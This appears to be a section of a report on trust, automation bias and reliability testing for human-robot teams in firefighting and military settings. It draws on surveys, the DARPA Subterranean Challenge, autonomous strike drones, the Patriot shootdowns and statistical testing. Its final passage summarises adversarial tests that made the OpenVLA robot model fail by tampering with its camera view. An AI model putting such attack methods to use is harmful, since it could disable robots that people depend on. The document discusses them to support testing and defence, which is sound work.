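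Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied experience with AI by surveying 9,000 members of the public in nine countries. Each person had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They could then change their answer after receiving advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The advice was right or wrong at random. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time. This rose to 25% in the middle and fell to 16% at the top.

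Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they know. But the curve counts every changed answer, whether the change was good or bad. The participants had also averaged only 53% in the practice rounds, barely better than chance. They had little reason to trust their own answers, so taking advice was reasonable, as it was in Holbrook's drone experiment. The top of the curve is also uncertain, because only 25 people correctly answered both of the questions that tested their knowledge of AI.

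Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. When the AI gave wrong advice about the easier pictures, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences. Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but the surveys were three years apart and the public sample came from nine countries.

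They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably a poor measure of distrust, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and there was nothing to reject. It covers 516 cadet trials, close to the number of easier rounds in which cadets would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524).

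The most useful result for designers is that the cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). Among the public, the rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Yet the "extensively tested" adviser was right no more often than the other. Trained users may pay attention to claims about testing, which helps them only if the claims are true.

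A good record and time spent together may also matter. In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), two experts said that a history of good performance would lead them to trust an autonomous teammate, and one named familiarity. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study of the difficulties the US Army may face in pairing soldiers with AI, notes that soldiers in the best small units recognise one another's silhouette and gait in the dark, and that the best staffs learn their commander's style and needs over time. Soldiers who knew a robot this well might notice when it behaved strangely, though a software update could make that knowledge out of date.

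### Whether the answers predict what people do

Stated attitudes can change with the wording of a question. Twenty-seven of the Australian cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot under complete human control, although their forces already use remote-controlled gun turrets. Galliott and Wyatt doubt these cadets would refuse to serve in a unit with such turrets, so the word "robot" may have put some of them off.

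*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reports another survey of war college officers, who supported the use of machines to direct soldiers in battle more than they trusted the machines. Officers might therefore approve a system and then check its every move, or use it reluctantly because they think an opponent will use one.

Trust is hard to measure with a questionnaire, even among soldiers using real equipment. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, collected data from 114 US soldiers at six events, from tabletop games to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. Their questionnaire asked soldiers to compare AI with a "battle buddy" on tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding friendly casualties. When they analysed how the answers were related, one group of apparently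 positive questions about trust ran opposite to the expected direction. They concluded that the questionnaire might not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

Giving users what they ask for may also not help them decide. In an experiment in *When Robots Say No* (Hunt, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot that declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained itself, but recovered better over time when it did. As with the transparency displays discussed earlier, higher trust doesn't show that players got better at telling good refusals from bad ones.

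Users also find it hard to ask about failures they have never imagined. Ruan's responders listed false information as an obstacle, but not an opponent planting it. Commanders do sometimes mention enemy interference. Lieutenant General Robert Rasch, who directed a US Army technology office, said in Breaking Defense's *Army eyeing first Human Machine Integrated Formations in 2027* that the Army didn't want an adversary taking over its robots. One of Lushenko's officers worried that China might have developed ways to compromise a technology it had adopted itself. But for the officers as a group, trust did not clearly depend on which other countries used the technology.

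Researchers can partly avoid this problem by watching people work before questioning them. Mezzacappa and colleagues spent a month with soldiers during training and mock battles, recording what they said and did. One live-fire event ended when all three drones had broken, which taught the researchers something about the equipment that they could not have learned from a questionnaire beforehand. A fire service could do this on a smaller scale by showing firefighters a map on which the print shop stays green after its robot has stopped reporting, and asking what they would do next. Some would probably ask for the time of the last reading.

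## Field trials, combat use and accident investigations

Field records include failures that firefighters and soldiers could not have asked about because nobody had thought of them. In one case, a robot fell over and then added a long, non-existent corridor to its team's map. The fullest public records come from a robotics competition and from investigations into deaths. Armies and manufacturers have published much less about the armed machines they want soldiers to rely on.

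### One supervisor and a cavern full of robots

The best-documented civilian case is the final of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year competition to explore tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves with robots. Eight teams competed in a cavern in Kentucky in September 2021. Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues (2022), in *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, explain that each team had 60 minutes to find 40 objects, including mannequins, mobile phones and gas-filled rooms. A team earned a point for each report that named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its actual position. Each team could submit only 45 reports, which discouraged guessing. The rules let only one person per team, the human supervisor, manage the robots during the run.

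DARPA (2021) gave the top two teams, CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61, 23 points each, and CERBERUS won because it scored its last point slightly earlier. Each team failed to score 17 of the 40 objects, so a commander who took either team's results as an all-clear would have been badly wrong.

Rock blocks radio, so CERBERUS's supervisor gave robots between 5 and 13 minutes to explore out of contact before turning back. With the return trip, a robot could be away for about twice that long. If a robot with a ten-minute limit has not reappeared after 20 minutes, something has probably gone wrong. Participants in the Bristol experiment had no such deadline for their rovers.

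Like radio contact, the supervisor's time was limited. CERBERUS had set its carbon dioxide alarm at 1,500 parts per million, half the level given in the rules, hoping to detect leaks from further away. One robot then sent 30 gas reports in five minutes, many of them updates on the same source. The supervisor had to work through these while directing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between minutes 15 and 33. A fire service should decide who will read the alarms before it makes its gas sensors more sensitive.

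With 18 minutes left, the team launched a drone to explore a high cavern. It flew up into the top of the staging area instead, because the software could not mark that space as off limits and the team had not used an older feature for getting a drone through the entrance first. A safety pilot was available at the entrance and landed the drone, which did not fly again. Deep in the cave, the team would have had only the supervisor and a radio link to handle a similar failure.

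### When and why a person took over

*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes the team MARBLE, which came third with 18 points and four robots. The paper is unusually precise about human intervention, listing each time the supervisor drove a robot by remote control after its launch.

| Minute | Length | Reason | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 min | Narrow cave corridor | Robot got through and found objects |
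| 22 | 10 min | Fog in the tunnel | Robot got through and found objects |
| 35 | 24 s | Precaution against leaving the course | Robot stayed on the course |
| 39 | 3 min 20 s | Stairs leading down | Failed because the link was intermittent |
| 50 | 21 s | Precaution against leaving the course | Robot stayed on the course |

These interventions took 18 minutes in total. The team calls its robots highly autonomous, and each worked alone most of the time, but the supervisor was driving one robot or another for nearly a third of the hour. The interventions were worthwhile, since eight of the 18 points followed from the first two. The paper's text attributes six of those points to the fog and two to the corridor, but its table of interventions reverses the figures, so one of them must be wrong.

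The failed attempt on the stairs shows that remote control may not work as a fallback, because a place that is hard for a robot to navigate may also be hard to reach by radio. The robot's sensors could not detect the stairs properly from above, so its software planned no route down. The supervisor tried to drive it instead, but the radio link kept dropping out.

The supervisor also found objects the software had missed. Five of the 18 points came from video the supervisor watched live or reviewed later. The team had added this video during the event after noticing that it had spare bandwidth. But the supervisor overlooked three objects because there was too much else to do. *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches* (2024) quotes an analysis of the final that calls the human teammate "often the critical performance limiter". That is true of the three missed objects, but MARBLE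 would have scored far fewer points without its supervisor.

Two of MARBLE's four robots failed before the end. One had a hardware fault after 37 minutes. Three minutes later, another slipped on a rock, fell and lost track of its position. This robot added the false corridor to the map. The program in the office building could make the same mistake if a robot fell on the stairs and kept sending readings.

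### A team that did well while its members failed

CSIRO Data61 tied for the highest score although three of its four ground robots were out of action by about minute 40. Both of its legged robots fell, and one of its two tracked robots lost a track on a mine rail. The first legged robot was out of radio range when it fell, but the other came close enough to copy some of its data and carry it back towards the entrance. The number of working robots would have been a poor measure of the team's performance.

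A moving obstacle had closed the passage behind the tracked robot, which now also blocked the only other route to a large cavern. The last working robot had to go through a cave too low for the drone on its back, so the supervisor launched the drone in a part of the cave that the team had already explored, simply to get rid of it.

In each of the two practice runs, a legged robot had fallen on the same stretch of railway track while out of contact. The supervisor remembered this and steered the robots away from that stretch in the final. Because knowledge of this operating limit came from the supervisor's experience, a replacement who had missed the practice runs might have sent a third robot onto the tracks. The robots' reports needed just as much judgement, since 174 of the 203 they sent during the hour were false alarms.

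These results come from single runs, which are poor predictors of later ones. According to *An Addendum to NeBula* (2025), Team CoSTAR scored 11 of 20 points in its second practice run, which lasted 30 minutes. In the final it had twice the time and twice as many objects but scored only 13, because the robots' internal locomotion systems failed. The paper stresses that the fault was not in the team's own autonomy equipment. That distinction matters to an engineer, but a firefighter waiting for a robot is left without one whichever part fails.

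The competition was also easier for the teams in some ways. They operated robots they had built themselves, and a crew of four had half an hour to set up. Nobody's life was in danger. The organisers planted traps, including a door that closed behind a robot, but nobody corrupted a robot's reports or jammed a particular link at the worst moment. Still, the organisers had surveyed every object's position, so anyone could count what the teams missed, which most other field records don't allow.

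### A drone that chose its own target

In January 2026 a small drone flew over a snow-covered Swedish test range, found several objects and ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable. It then flew to the vehicle and dropped an explosive. TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* reports that people set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it, and that a pilot stood by but did not intervene. The test was part of BAE Systems Bofors' Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA) programme, with software from the Swedish start-up Scaleout Systems. Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* reports that the search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320.

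The public evidence for this is mostly Scaleout's demonstration video and press reports. TechRadar points out that BAE's own release about the event does not mention the strike. One successful mission shows that the drone can do the task, but not how often it would pick the wrong vehicle. The published accounts do not give the number of earlier attempts.

Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga in Sweden at −18°C and explains how a system of this kind works. Tom's Hardware treats the demonstration as a separate test. The drone's software labels the vehicles it detects and estimates where they are. It then ranks them with a weighted score, and the drone flies towards the one with the highest score. If the drone loses sight of the target, it heads for the last known position and keeps looking.

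The drone has no sensor for measuring distance, so it works out the distance from how large a known type of vehicle appears:

distance = focal length × real height / height in the image

If the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels and a vehicle three metres tall takes up 60 pixels in height, the vehicle is 50 metres away. A half-size dummy placed at the same distance by an adversary takes up only 30 pixels, so a formula that assumes a height of three metres puts it 100 metres away. Scaleout reports that the system averages many estimates and ends up within one or two metres of the target's true position. Averaging reduces random errors, but it would not correct this one, because every frame would overestimate the distance.

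Scaleout acknowledges that heavy fog made detection harder for its software. It does not say how many flights it made, how often the software missed a vehicle or chose the wrong one, or whether anyone tried jamming or decoys.

The pilot in reserve can take over only while the link to the drone works. TechRadar reports that the drone stayed connected throughout the ALMA test. But the main attraction of onboard software is that the drone can carry on when jamming cuts the link, and the pilot could not intervene then. Scaleout did cut a connection deliberately in a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force. According to Tom's Hardware, the disconnected computer kept detecting objects and sent its records when the link returned. But that computer was in a laboratory in Uppsala, so the demonstration did not show how an armed drone in flight would behave.

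### Two hundred flights and dozens of replica mines

In a British test on 28 April 2026, eight quadcopters took off by themselves in Wales, according to izvestia.kiev.ua, a Ukrainian news site summarising a report in *The Telegraph*. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets standing in for an armoured column. After a human operator gave permission to attack, the drones carried out a simulated bombing. The developer, Applied Intuition UK, had built the swarm with other British firms in four months. Janes photographed pilots standing by at the test and reports that the company declined to give further details of its contract, citing Ministry of Defence restrictions.

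RBC-Ukraine reports more than 200 test flights. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many flights involved all eight drones, how often a pilot stepped in and what counted as a failure. The developers were also building the software during those four months, so early flights may have tested something quite different from the final version. Even 200 flights of one version without a failure would put only a loose upper limit on its failure rate.

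According to the reports, only a person can authorise lethal force. This is a meaningful restriction, but the operator relies on what the drones show. If the swarm labels a bus as an armoured vehicle, the operator needs a clear picture and enough time to notice the error. In Holbrook's drone experiment, people with the final say often deferred to a machine's guesses. The accounts of the British test omit what the operator saw, how long the decision took and whether any targets were decoys.

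In the British Army's trial of mine-detecting drones, Dstl placed dozens of replica mines and munitions on varied ground at an Essex base over several weeks. The testers knew where each one was, so they could count the drones' errors. The UK government's *AI-powered drones to detect explosive threats and protect military personnel* calls the trial a success but does not say how many replicas the drones found or how many false alarms they raised. A bomb-disposal team needs both numbers. If the drones find 19 mines out of 20, they can speed up a search, but nobody should rely on them alone to decide that a field is safe to cross.

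The announcement also praises how quickly the testers could retrain the software to recognise new threats. Fast retraining is useful when an adversary changes its mines, but retraining can make the software worse at recognising the old ones, so a soldier would want to know which version the testers measured.

RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* observes that people often cite swarming as an important future capability with little understanding of what is possible today. Announcements that report only successes probably contribute to this.

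### Six thousand strikes in Ukraine

Software has guided many drones used in combat through the last part of their flight. With this terminal guidance, an operator typically selects a target on the video, and the drone then tracks it and steers itself toward it. This helps because jamming, or flying low behind a hill, often cuts the video link just before impact.

The best-known public figure for autonomous strikes in Ukraine comes from Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone software company Auterion. He said drones that Auterion supports had carried out about 6,000, according to RTVI, a Russian-language news outlet summarising a Bloomberg report. Meier also said that drones with onboard computer vision had struck targets hundreds of times using automatic recognition, and that a person must currently confirm any target the software selects.

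These figures suggest that Ukrainian forces find the technology useful, since they have kept using it. They do not give an error rate, which depends on the number of attempts. A total of 6,000 strikes would be a success rate of about 86% if there were 7,000 attempts, but only 20% if there were 30,000. It is also unclear whether a "strike" means that the drone hit something, hit the vehicle the operator had chosen or merely attacked. The figure also covers different kinds of autonomy. Following a vehicle that a person has picked out is much easier than deciding which vehicle to attack, so thousands of successes at the first task would be weak evidence of reliability at the second.

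Some errors may never be recorded. A drone destroys itself when it hits, and if jamming has cut the video, the operator may not know what it hit. Units may be able to check with a second drone, but they are more likely to do so for an important target. Secrecy also has a legitimate purpose, because Russia would learn how to defeat the drones from a published table of failures by weather, terrain and type of jamming.

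Auterion's demonstrations have the same gap. In Maryland, an operator assigned five drones to different parts of a tank about 200 metres away, and they flew into it carrying chalk instead of explosives. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Auterion Demonstrates One-Operator Drone Swarm Strike in U.S. Live-Fire Test* reports the company's account of another test, in which one operator assigned three drones to three targets and all three hit. A buyer could learn much more from a list of every launch, including any that the operator aborted or in which the drone lost its target.

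### A robot that did not come back from Fukushima

Nuclear engineers have sometimes been more open about losing a robot. Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues (2013) describe the use and loss of Quince, a tracked rescue robot, after the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station. Thick concrete walls would have blocked radio signals, so the engineers had it communicate by cable. On its first mission, it could not install a water gauge in the basement because a stair landing was too narrow. It later measured radiation on the upper floors of the reactor buildings, where people could have stayed only briefly.

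In October 2011, Quince's cable failed while the robot was returning from its sixth mission, and the operators had to leave the robot on the third floor of the Unit 2 building. The cable had solved the problem of lost radio contact, but it could snag on anything the robot had driven around. The engineers then prepared two successors that could also communicate by radio, so that one could act as a relay if the other's cable broke.

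The record is valuable because it documents what failed and what the engineers changed, but six missions with one robot are too few to give a useful failure rate. The record also shows why a robot can be worth using even when it may well not return. Losing Quince meant losing money and time, but sending a person to take the same measurements would have exposed them to dangerous radiation. That reasoning would not apply if a firefighter were following the robot.

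### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The most thorough public record of people relying too much on a machine in combat concerns the Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22–23 March. According to the Royal Air Force's Board of Inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot's computer classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot's crew saw it apparently coming straight at them. They sent an electronic request for a friendly identification signal and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both men in the Tornado.

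The Board found several causes. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types worldwide instead of the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery could have tried a second, unencrypted identification code, but it had not loaded the codes. Much of its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had limited contact with headquarters and could not easily get a second opinion. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and reacting quickly, with little on spotting false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

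A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy than a friendly reply is of a friend, because equipment breaks and codes go missing. The crew had two signs of danger, the classification and the missing reply, but their screens did not show that each had an innocent explanation.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre recounts that after the Tornado incident crews kept their launchers on standby, so that a person would have to act before the system could fire. When a missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare them. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. The officer misunderstood what the order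 would do, much as a firefighter could misunderstand a green room on the tablet.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, published a summary of its own review in 2005. The board found that the identification system had performed poorly and that the Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. This approach would have made sense during a heavy missile attack, when people could not have kept up, but the Patriots faced only nine ballistic missiles in the campaign, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

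Because there were so few missiles and so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a rare mistake mattered. If the Patriots had misclassified one friendly sortie in 10,000 as a missile, there would have been about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of the apparent missiles would have been friendly aircraft. A crew told that the computer was wrong only once in 10,000 sorties would probably have trusted its missile alerts far more than was justified. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, and changing the software, displays and training to make this possible.

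John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the incidents for the US Army, emphasised the "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" behind them. That criticism fits the system as a whole better than it fits the crew that shot down the Tornado. They had been taught to trust the computer and, without the codes or a link to headquarters, had little to check it against. A warning not to trust it would not have changed that, and if the missile had been real, hesitating might have killed them.

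Inquiries like these have an advantage over manufacturers' announcements because the investigators could question witnesses and had the authority to criticise their own side. But they knew from the start that the target was friendly, which made the clues to that easier to see than they were at the time. Inquiries also normally begin only after something terrible has happened. If other crews saw the same false classifications and held their fire, those cases are mostly missing from the public record, so we cannot tell from the two shootdowns how often crews caught the computer's mistakes.

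### Tower 22

An attack in January 2024 seemed at first to involve the opposite mistake. A drone hit Tower 22, a US base in Jordan, killing three American soldiers and wounding dozens. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two anonymous officials, who said that according to preliminary accounts the drone flew in low while an American drone was returning to the base. Nobody tried to shoot it down, possibly because the defenders confused the two, the officials said.

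*The Washington Post* soon reported a different early assessment, that the drone had probably flown too low for the base to detect. In that case the defenders needed better sensors, whereas if they had seen the drone and taken it for their own, they needed better identification, perhaps a fixed route and time for returning drones. An army that acted on the first report alone might have paid for better identification when it needed better sensors.

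The first explanation describes a plausible way to attack a hybrid team. An adversary who knows when friendly drones return can send its own at the same time, although neither report shows that the attackers did this deliberately. This possibility also makes the Patriot's problem hard to fix. Telling crews to hold fire unless they are sure would have saved the Tornado, but it would also help an enemy drone that arrives alongside a friendly one.

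### Ninety drones in Darling Harbour

In May 2026, about a thousand drones were performing above Darling Harbour for the Vivid Sydney festival when many suddenly left formation. Almost 90 fell into the water. *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt and that the failure was blamed on radio interference.

The number matters more because the drones failed at the same time. Suppose each drone has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a show from a fault of its own, such as a bad battery. A show with a thousand drones would then lose about one on average, and losing 90 would be practically impossible. The drones must have had something in common that failed or came under strain, and interference with a shared radio signal would fit. Adding another hundred drones of the same kind would not have prevented this common-cause failure.

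More than 900 drones did not fall, and the news report does not explain why. They may have been further from the source of the interference, or they may have handled the same bad signal better. Knowing which would help anyone planning a swarm for a rescue or an attack, because an adversary with a stronger transmitter could bring down drones that were saved only by distance, whereas if software saved them, the operator could copy it to the drones that fell.

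## What testing can show about a team, with and without an adversary

Most of the field records omit how many times the team tried, a number that any test can supply. When every attempt has succeeded, a short calculation gives the failure rate that the results can support. These rates are sobering even for a single robot that faces only accidental hazards.

### How many flawless missions support a claim

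Suppose a robot fails in a fraction p of missions, and each mission is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n missions without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. A fire service that wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below p needs enough missions to make that chance 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Claimed failure rate | Missions needed, all without failure |
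|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Two hundred missions without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1.5% (1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015). Even if all of the British swarm's 200-odd flights had been flawless, they would have supported only a slightly stronger claim. At a failure rate of 1.5%, a service that used the robot 200 times a year would see about three failures a year. To allow for one failure during the tests and still support the 1% claim, the service has to plan for 473 missions instead of 299.

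As *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains, "95% confidence" in a bound means that a system with a failure rate above it would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean record. This is easy to misread as a 95% chance that the failure rate is below the bound, but that chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets the strictest reliability standards. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a flight computer that may fail in only one of a billion ten-hour missions. Engineers testing one copy would wait about 1.14 million years on average for the first failure, and those testing 10,000 copies would wait about 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High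 Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a different argument. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer with no earlier knowledge of it can expect only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing.

Few hybrid teams need anything like that standard. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because surgeons make mistakes too. The same applies to a robot that enters a gas-filled room in place of a person. A fire service could realistically test a claim of 1%, and perhaps 0.1%.

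### What the calculation assumes

The calculation holds only if the missions are independent, nobody changes the system, and each condition comes up as often in the tests as it will in use.

Missions are not independent if a crew runs all 299 in one training building on one dry afternoon. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for this with a second unknown, the chance that a run fails when the previous run failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a self-driving car's safety monitor and an assessor who has some doubt that the tests are independent. As failure-free results accumulate, the confidence that the assessor can justify first rises and then falls towards zero, because a very long series without failures could mean that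 conditions stayed easy throughout. Thirty missions in each of ten buildings are therefore better evidence than 300 in one.

Changing the software also invalidates the calculation. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) accepts test results as support for a reliability claim only if they come from the same version. A repair usually helps, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that it can also introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the new fault may be. Repairs also bring diminishing returns, because engineers first find and fix the faults that show up most often. In one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures grew less than fourfold while total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

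Littlewood and Strigini describe reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment. They knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its failure rate in another. If a robot completes 299 flawless searches of offices, those searches don't establish its failure rate in a ship's engine room.

### What Bayesian methods and simulation add

An assessor usually knows something before testing begins, such as how earlier models of the robot performed. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results, but they normally need a complete "prior", which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, so an assessor can get a reassuring result by choosing an optimistic one.

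Conservative Bayesian inference reduces this danger. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is at most 0.1%". The method then searches all the priors that fit the statement for the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim. For n missions without a failure, the result has this form:

confidence = a(1 − q)ⁿ / [a(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

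Here a is the assessor's earlier confidence that the failure rate is at most q, and b is the rate in the claim. With a = 0.9, q = 0.1% and b = 1%, the robot needs 83 flawless missions to reach 95% confidence, compared with 299 in the table. With a = 0.5, it needs 326. The reduction from 299 to 83 comes entirely from the earlier confidence, so a user who is told that 83 missions were enough needs to know what the 90% is based on.

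Salako and Muhammad also show that confidence in a system depends heavily on what its failure records include. Their car monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In one of their scenarios, the monitor fails once after a very long clean record. An assessor who takes account of the kind of failure then needs roughly a thousand times as many further successes to regain 95% confidence as one who records only "a failure". With weaker prior knowledge, no number of successes is enough. This is because, if a good monitor might never miss a danger, a single miss is strong evidence that this one is not good. A fire service should therefore log whether a gas sensor missed a leak or raised a false alarm.

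Simulation can run far more missions than a training building can. It also lets testers use importance sampling, which means testing a rare condition more often than it occurs and then giving each failure less weight. Suppose thick smoke and lost radio contact coincide in one mission in 1,000, and the robot fails in a fifth of those missions but never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 0.02%, so random testing would take about 5,000 missions to produce one failure. If half of the simulated missions have both smoke and radio loss, the robot fails about once every ten missions, and testers count each failure as 1/500 of a failure when they estimate the true rate.

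This works only if the one-in-1,000 figure is right and the simulated smoke affects the sensors as real smoke does. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* accepts that simulation might make it feasible to test a complete system enough, if there is good reason to believe the simulation is realistic. So the service still needs real missions to check the simulator, though not necessarily thousands.

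### Why a team is harder to test than its members

Eight drones might each be in one of five modes: searching, returning, waiting for a link, hovering with a fault, or landing under a pilot's control. Together they have 5⁸, or 390,625, joint states. At ten minutes per state, testing each one once would take more than seven years of continuous flying. Those tests would still not cover the order and timing of events. The eight drones could lose radio contact in 40,320 orders, and the third loss may matter only if it comes before the supervisor has dealt with the first two.

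If a team completes 299 missions without a failure, under conditions like those it will meet in use, the result supports a failure rate below 1%, however many states the team has. But this holds only for the mix of states that those missions happened to produce. The result does not show which untested states are dangerous, and a commander needs to know this when two drones have just gone silent.

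The system being tested is supposed to stay the same between tests, and the team's people are part of that system. Replacing the CSIRO supervisor, who knew from practice where the robots tended to fall, would have made it a different team, even with the same software. People also learn and get tired from one test to the next. A simulator cannot easily reproduce a supervisor who has just received 30 gas alarms in five minutes.

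Since testing whole teams is expensive, it is tempting to test the members separately and multiply their failure rates.

### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose each of five drones fails in 5% of missions. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail in the same mission is

0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0000003

or about 3 in 10 million. Now suppose that a tenth of each drone's failures come from something that disables all of them, such as interference with a radio signal they share. The chance that all five fail together is then at least

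0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

or 5 in 1,000, which is 16,000 times higher. Each drone on its own is exactly as reliable as before, so tests of single drones could not tell the two cases apart. A sixth drone would make a total loss 20 times rarer if failures were independent, but would hardly change the 5 in 1,000.

Testing the drones together may not expose the problem either. If a shared failure occurs in 5 missions out of 1,000, the chance of seeing none in 200 missions is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. A developer could complete those 200 missions without a total loss and wrongly conclude that the drones fail independently.

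A common safeguard in software is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. Butler and Finelli warned that testing can fail to reveal how often the versions fail together. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing will most likely show no joint failure. An engineer who then assumed the versions fail independently would estimate the joint failure rate at about 3 in 100 million per hour, when it is really more than 300 times higher. In the best-known experiment, by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict.

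Separate teams do make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini give a further reason for joint failures, which is that some inputs are difficult for every version. The same can happen with sensors that have nothing in common. Suppose two robots with different gas sensors each miss 1% of leaks in nine rooms out of ten and 41% in the tenth, which is full of solvent fumes. Each misses 5% overall. Independence would imply that both miss a leak 0.25% of the time, but the true figure is

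0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² ≈ 1.7%

Buying from two makers still helps, since 1.7% is better than 5%, but by much less than the specifications suggest. A test team can learn more by creating a shared cause of failure, for example by cutting every drone's link at once, than by waiting for one to occur. Such a test shows how the team responds to the failure, but not how often the failure will happen.

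### What changes when an opponent looks for the fault

A robot with a fault that appears in only one of 10,000 equally likely conditions has about a 97% chance of passing 299 random missions. The fault may be acceptable if only chance can trigger it, because the robot will then fail in 0.01% of missions. But an opponent who can create the condition, like the one spilling solvent in the print shop, can make the robot fail whenever they choose. Doing this in one mission out of 20 would raise the failure rate to about 5%, which is 500 times the rate from chance alone.

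More random testing does not solve this, because the adversary now decides how often each condition occurs. Importance sampling fails for the same reason. Its weight of 1/500 assumed that smoke and radio loss would coincide only by chance. Earlier successes may even make things worse, because they lead to the robot being more widely used, which gives an opponent more reason to study it.

Making a team harder to attack can also make it harder to test. Littlewood and Strigini observe that military designers protect against the enemy largely through sophisticated technology, whereas safety from a system's own faults calls for simple, conservative designs. For example, software that switches radio frequencies to avoid jamming adds modes, and each mode adds to the combinations of states the team can be in, which leaves more to test.

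### How adversarial testing works

In adversarial testing, the testers play the opponent and search for conditions that make the team fail. Their results depend on what they are allowed to know and do. Testers with "white-box" access can examine the software's internal workings, while those with "black-box" access see only how it responds. "Grey-box" access lies in between. Whoever sets up the test must also decide whether testers may only place objects in a building, or may also send messages to the team or control one of its members.

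*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) suggests how much an attacker's access to a model matters. Its testers tried to make OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, fail at simulated tasks by tampering with its camera's view. OpenVLA failed every time when they had white-box access, and 86.0% or 79.3% of the time when they had black-box access, depending on how realistically the simulation presented the tampering.

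For comparison, the failure rate was 23.5% when nobody interfered. Adding an ordinary object of the same kind raised it to 39.5%. Part of the weakness therefore doesn't depend on an adversary, and clutter in a burning office might cause some of the same failures.

The black-box figure holds only while opponents don't have the software, and they may get it by capturing a robot or downloading the model the robot uses.

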